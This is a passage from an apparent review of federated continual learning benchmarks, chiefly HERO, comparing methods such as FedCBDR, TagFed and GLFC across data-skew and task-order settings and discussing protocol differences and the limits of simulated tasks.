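### The effect of reversing the tasks

Li and colleagues also trained four of the methods on the different kinds of image in reverse order. On the digits, final accuracy fell from 80.1% to 75.8% for FedAvg, from 84.1% to 79.6% for Re-Fed and from 83.0% to 74.5% for FOT. FOT went from 3 points above FedAvg to 1 point below it. On the 31 kinds of office object, all four methods lost between 7 and 9 points.

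These losses are larger than most of the gaps between methods, and nobody can choose the order in a real deployment. A test that uses a single order can make one method look better than another only because the order suited it.

### How HERO separates skewed data from different task orders

In most experiments, clients differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to tell why a method failed. HERO creates its test data in three steps that researchers can change separately:

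1. It divides the classes randomly into ten tasks.
2. It shares out each task's images among the clients. A parameter α sets how evenly it does this, and lower values produce more client data skew.
3. It gives each client an order in which to learn the tasks. A parameter ρ sets how much the orders differ, and at 0 they are all the same.

HERO saves the result and a list of which clients take part in each round, so every method trains and is tested on the same files.

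HERO measures how different two clients' task orders are by counting the pairs of tasks they meet in opposite order. The orders 1, 2, 3, 4 and 2, 1, 4, 3 differ on two of the six pairs, or 33%. Two random orders differ on half the pairs on average. With ρ at its maximum of 1, clients' orders differed on 49% of pairs, so they were essentially random.

The benchmark's "mild" setting has little data skew. HERO's measure of skew is 0.01 in the easy setting, 0.03 in the mild one and 0.31 in the hardest, so the mild setting mainly tests different task orders.

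HERO reports final average accuracy, average forgetting, and the accuracy of the lowest-scoring 10% of clients. With 20 clients, this last score is the mean of the two lowest accuracies. It is meant to reveal a hospital for which the shared model works badly, which the average over all clients can hide.

Some gap between the two scores would appear by chance, however. If the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-100 are spread over 20 clients, each client has 500. For a model that is right half the time, accuracy measured on 500 images has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points from chance alone, and the two unluckiest clients out of 20 would be expected to score 3 to 4 points below the average. In HERO's easy setting, the gap was about 3 points for most methods. The lower score clearly identifies clients the model serves badly only in the harder settings, where the gap reached 7 to 10 points.

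### What FedCBDR and TagFed do

FedCBDR and TagFed did best in HERO. To protect old classes, FedCBDR stores real images, and TagFed reserves part of the network for each task.

Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Class-wise Balancing Data Replay for Federated Class-Incremental Learning*, identify a weakness in ordinary replay. Each client chooses what to store without knowing what the others have, so together they may store many images of cats and none of foxes. When the researchers tested Re-Fed on CIFAR-100, one class disappeared from all the clients' stores.

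In FedCBDR, the server coordinates which images the clients store. Each client computes the features of its images, scrambles them by multiplying by random matrices, and sends the result to the server. The server analyses all the scrambled features together, and each client obtains a *leverage score* for every image, which measures how much the image contributes that others don't. The server then picks images at random, with higher-scoring images more likely to be picked, and tells each client which of its own to store.

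Suppose there are four cat photographs, all with features (1, 0), and one fox photograph with features (0, 1). Each cat has a leverage score of 1/4, because any of the others could replace it, and the fox has a score of 1. The scores in each class add up to 1, so the two classes are equally likely to be picked even though there are four times as many cats. Real features vary more than this, but the same principle applies.

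FedCBDR also adjusts the training loss to give old images more weight and new ones less, but this added little accuracy. In Qi and colleagues' test with ten tasks on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 9.6% with no protection, 10.3% with the adjusted loss alone, 46.5% with balanced replay alone and 47.8% with both.

The scrambling hides individual images, but one of the two matrices is the same for all clients. A client that colluded with the server could undo that part and recover another client's table of feature products (the G that FedIAL's clients summarise). The server can also tell from the leverage scores which clients hold unusual images.

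*Traceable Federated Continual Learning* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2024) introduces TagFed, a method designed for tasks that come back. A client trains on a task, removes the weights that matter least, and freezes the rest as that task's sub-network. For a later task, the client trains the weights that are still free and can reuse frozen ones without changing them. If a task returns, the client recognises it by its labels and improves a copy of the old sub-network.

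Averaging would change frozen weights, so clients send features and predictions to the server instead. The server groups these by task, trains one model for each group, and returns that model's predictions for clients to learn from. Clients working on unrelated tasks therefore never mix their updates.

In Wang and colleagues' own test, TagFed finished ten CIFAR-100 tasks with 78.4% accuracy. Without cooperation through the server it still reached 75.8%, so most of the benefit came from the sub-networks. The test used a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet and repeated many of the tasks. Each task also took a tenth of the network, so an eleventh task would have had no free weights.

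### How the ranking changes in HERO

The table gives final average accuracy on CIFAR-100, in per cent. "Both" is HERO's hardest setting, which combines very skewed client data with random task orders. Re-Fed+ is a successor to Re-Fed.

| Method | Easy | Skewed clients | Different orders | Both | Both: worst two clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each client alone | 34.2 | 26.5 | 24.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 |
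| FedAvg | 37.4 | 29.4 | 27.6 | 22.7 | 13.2 |
| TARGET | 32.8 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 25.4 | 18.9 |
| LANDER | 43.2 | 35.5 | 34.2 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| MFCL | 44.8 | 36.8 | 35.5 | 31.8 | 22.8 |
| Re-Fed+ | 47.9 | 39.5 | 38.6 | 36.2 | 28.4 |
| LGA | 49.7 | 43.3 | 44.8 | 42.0 | 34.7 |
| GLFC | 50.1 | 41.1 | 39.9 | 32.6 | 22.5 |
| TagFed | 50.7 | 44.1 | 45.5 | 42.8 | 35.9 |
| FedCBDR | 53.9 | 45.9 | 41.1 | 39.7 | 31.9 |

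FedCBDR leads TagFed by 3 points in the easy setting and trails it by 3 in the hardest. The middle columns show that this is because FedCBDR copes worse with different task orders, which lowered its score by almost 13 points but TagFed's by only 5. Skewed data lowered FedCBDR's score by 8. This fits how the methods work. FedCBDR balances its stores by comparing all clients' images of the current task, which is difficult when each client is on a different task. TagFed groups clients by task, so different orders should affect it less.

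GLFC and its successor LGA are level in the easy setting, but LGA leads by more than 9 points in the hardest. LGA weights the classes of each earlier task separately, which probably helps when clients have learned those tasks at different times. TagFed's lead over LGA is smaller than the variation between runs.

Results on TinyImageNet were similar. Between the easy and hardest settings, FedCBDR fell from 38.2% to 27.4%, TagFed from 36.8% to 29.4%, and FedAvg from 22.8% to 13.3%.

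In Nguyen and colleagues' table for CIFAR-100, TARGET scored below FedAvg in the easy setting, with skewed clients and with different orders. It overtook FedAvg only when skewed clients and different orders were combined. In the easy setting it also scored below clients training alone. These results contradict their statement that the specialised methods consistently beat FedAvg and training alone.

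The forgetting scores help explain why. Final average accuracy plus average forgetting equals the average of the best accuracies a model reached on its tasks. For FedAvg in the easy setting this is 37.4 + 57.2 = 94.6%, and for TARGET it is 32.8 + 36.4 = 69.2%. TARGET forgot 21 points less than FedAvg, but its best accuracies averaged 25 points lower, so it still finished behind.

The results for clients training alone cast doubt on the measured effect of task order. A client that trains alone can't be affected by the order in which other clients learn, and its own order shouldn't matter on average because HERO assigns classes to tasks at random. Yet when clients learned tasks in different orders, the score for training alone fell from 34.2% to 24.8%, almost exactly as much as FedAvg's. Five repetitions varied by only 2 to 3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop, and Nguyen and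 colleagues don't explain it. Something else in the test may have changed along with the order, in which case the losses in that column overstate the harm that clients do to each other. The differences between methods are more reliable because every method faced the same conditions.

### Molecules whose structure changes

HERO also includes a test of domain-incremental learning, in which only the inputs change. The model predicts 128 yes-or-no properties of molecules, each the result of a laboratory test. HERO sorts the molecules by *scaffold*, the core structure to which other atoms are attached, and divides them into groups that arrive one after another.

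Nguyen and colleagues score it by average precision, which is high when the model ranks molecules that have a property above those that don't. Accuracy would be misleading because most properties are rare, so a model that always answered "no" would score well. Many labels are missing, and the score covers only those that are present.

| Method | 5 groups | 15 groups | 25 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
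| FedAvg | 22.4 | 20.6 | 19.2 |
| POWER | 24.4 | 22.7 | 21.5 |
| MOTION | 25.6 | 24.0 | 22.8 |

POWER and MOTION are continual learning methods for graphs, such as atoms joined by bonds. The methods designed for images could not be included without major changes. When the same molecules were split into more groups, every method did worse and forgot more. FedAvg's forgetting rose from 4.2 to 7.6 points, and MOTION's from 1.8 to 3.9.

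How finely the researchers split the data therefore affects the score about as much as the choice between FedAvg and the best method. The splits here at least have a clear meaning, since a chemist moving from one family of compounds to another would face the same kind of change. The order of the groups is still artificial, because HERO doesn't follow the dates when the molecules were tested.

### Why GLFC scores 26.7% in one benchmark and 50.1% in the other

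GLFC nearly doubles its score between the two benchmarks, on the same images, with the same number of tasks and clients. HERO's figure is very close to the 50.0% in the original GLFC paper. The two set-ups differ as follows:

| | Li and colleagues | HERO, easy setting |
|---|---|---|
| Clients per round | 8 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Passes over the data per round | 20 | 5 |
| Rounds | 80 | 40 per task |
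| Client data skew (α) | 1.0 | 100 |
| Images stored | 1,000 | Set separately for each method |
| Repetitions | 2 | 5 |

Differences in data skew can account for at most 9 of the 23 points. A lower α makes the data more uneven, and HERO measured the effect on GLFC. At an α of 0.1, far more skewed than anything in Li and colleagues' CIFAR-100 test, GLFC still scored 41.1%. Even in HERO's hardest setting, GLFC scored 6 points higher than in the other benchmark.

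The amount of training differs more. If Li and colleagues' 80 rounds apply to each task and their cap on steps doesn't cut training short, the average client makes 20 × 80 × 0.4 = 640 passes over a task's data. In HERO it makes 5 × 40 × 0.25 = 50. Longer training on new classes can make a model forget more of the old ones, and 20 passes in a row let clients' models move further apart before the server averages them. Neither paper tested this directly.

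The stored images could also matter. In GLFC's original test, clients stored twice as many images, and storing fewer lowered its accuracy. Li and colleagues also replaced the image selection rules of many methods, apparently including GLFC, with random selection.

The most important difference may be the starting network. Nguyen and colleagues don't name the network that HERO uses or state whether it was pretrained, but the scores suggest it may have been. In the easy setting, each client has about 250 images of a task, or 25 of each class. Clients training alone on so few images reached an average best accuracy of 34.2 + 55.4 = 89.6%. That would be extraordinary for a network starting from random weights, but much less surprising for one pretrained on a large collection of photographs. HERO also tests each client on its own test images, though this should make little difference with such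 even data.

A third set of results, from the FedCBDR paper, shows how much the protocol affects the comparison between methods. Qi and colleagues also split CIFAR-100 into ten tasks, but used five clients. The plain method in the table is federated training without protection against forgetting.

| Method | Qi and colleagues | Li and colleagues | HERO, easy setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain federated training | 9.6 | 25.1 | 37.4 |
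| TARGET | 24.2 | 24.0 | 32.8 |
| LANDER | 37.4 | – | 43.2 |
| Re-Fed (Re-Fed+ in HERO) | 41.0 | 27.6 | 47.9 |
| FedCBDR | 47.8 | – | 53.9 |

TARGET scores almost the same in the first two tests, but it beats plain training by 15 points in one and loses by 1 in the other because the baseline's score changed. The 9.6% is what one would expect from a model that remembers only the last ten classes. Scores of 25.1% and 37.4% mean that the plain model kept a good deal of what it had learned. In Li and colleagues' case, this may be because the baseline had access to old samples. They list FedAvg among the methods that keep such samples and vary its memory along with that of the others, although they also report a separate version of FedAvg with replay.

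Only part of the ranking stays the same when the protocol changes. Storing real images beat using TARGET's artificial ones in all three tests, but the margin was 17 points in one and 4 in another. The gaps reported in any single paper are therefore a poor guide to how much an organisation with different clients would gain.

Common rules also don't guarantee that each method performs at its best. Li and colleagues mostly used the settings in each method's published code, which its developers had tuned for another test. This matters for a method like TARGET, which is sensitive to the weight on distillation. Tuning every method for every test setting would be fairer but would take much more computing time. HERO's main results already required 900 training runs, which Nguyen and colleagues estimate at 2,925 to 5,850 hours on a graphics processor.

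### What simulated tasks leave out

Both benchmarks simulate change by splitting a fixed dataset into tasks. CIFAR-100 images have no dates, so a researcher decides the order in which classes appear, such as lorries in the third task and foxes in the seventh. In practice, new classes rarely arrive in equal groups of ten, and old ones don't disappear as soon as new ones appear.

The boundaries between tasks are also fixed. In HERO, every client spends 40 rounds on each task before moving on. A method doesn't have to detect changes or avoid false alarms. Detecting change was the hardest part of the problem for FedDrift and for the Beijing stations, and neither benchmark measures it.

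They also don't test the model on later data, so each score covers only tasks it has already learned. The model can't be tested on new classes in advance, because the classifier has no output for them yet. But the molecules, digits and office photographs keep the same answers, so the researchers could have tested each model on the next group before training on it. That would have shown how well the model copes with a change it hasn't seen.

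Every client in HERO takes part in training at some point and eventually learns every task. If the random division leaves a client with no images for a task, HERO moves a few to that client. This keeps the comparison clean, but it excludes the hospital that never sees a certain disease and so needs the shared model. It also excludes clients that join after training. Adding such clients would not be enough by itself, since Yuan and colleagues found that dividing images by label can almost hide the difference between old and new clients.

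Both benchmarks also omit the strongest recent methods, FedIAL, STSA and FedRAN, which freeze a pretrained backbone and calculate the classifier directly. HERO's collection contains methods that depend on pretrained models, including the tail anchors of Yu and colleagues, but the main comparison leaves them out because their assumptions differ. This is reasonable for comparing ways of preventing forgetting, but it doesn't show an organisation choosing a system today whether any of the ten methods in HERO's table beats a frozen backbone with a simple classifier. Language models that follow instructions are also absent.

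The benchmarks also do not cover privacy. Nguyen and colleagues warn that methods which exchange prototypes, artificial samples or other statistics may expose more information, and that HERO does not replace a formal privacy analysis. Adding enough noise to a method's updates for differential privacy could change its rank.

### Tests on data with real dates

Some researchers do use data in the order it was recorded. A 2026 survey by Gholizade and colleagues lists studies on streams from smart grids, energy use, industrial machines and networks of connected devices. Many of these studies track a model's performance as new data arrives. Others use a *test-then-train* procedure, in which the model predicts each new example before learning from it, as the Beijing stations' model did.

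The survey groups these studies by application. For the four groups that use real streams without marked tasks, it lists measures such as accuracy, forecast error, communication and delay, but not forgetting. The tests on real streams mostly measure accuracy on later data but not forgetting, the opposite of the simulated tests. The survey also notes that researchers have usually divided even real data among imaginary clients.

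Hallak and Kem's 2026 study of air quality is one of the few that combine real dates, real clients and both kinds of measurement, but it covers only one city. The satellite images used to test FedDrift also have real dates and regions, but that test has only five clients. No new classes appear in either test.

Researchers could run this kind of test on HERO, because they can add a dataset by supplying files in its format. None of the twelve datasets HERO currently lists is arranged by date. The list does not include CLEAR, a continual-learning benchmark of real-world photographs that change over time, which Nguyen and colleagues cite as an example of a realistic stream.
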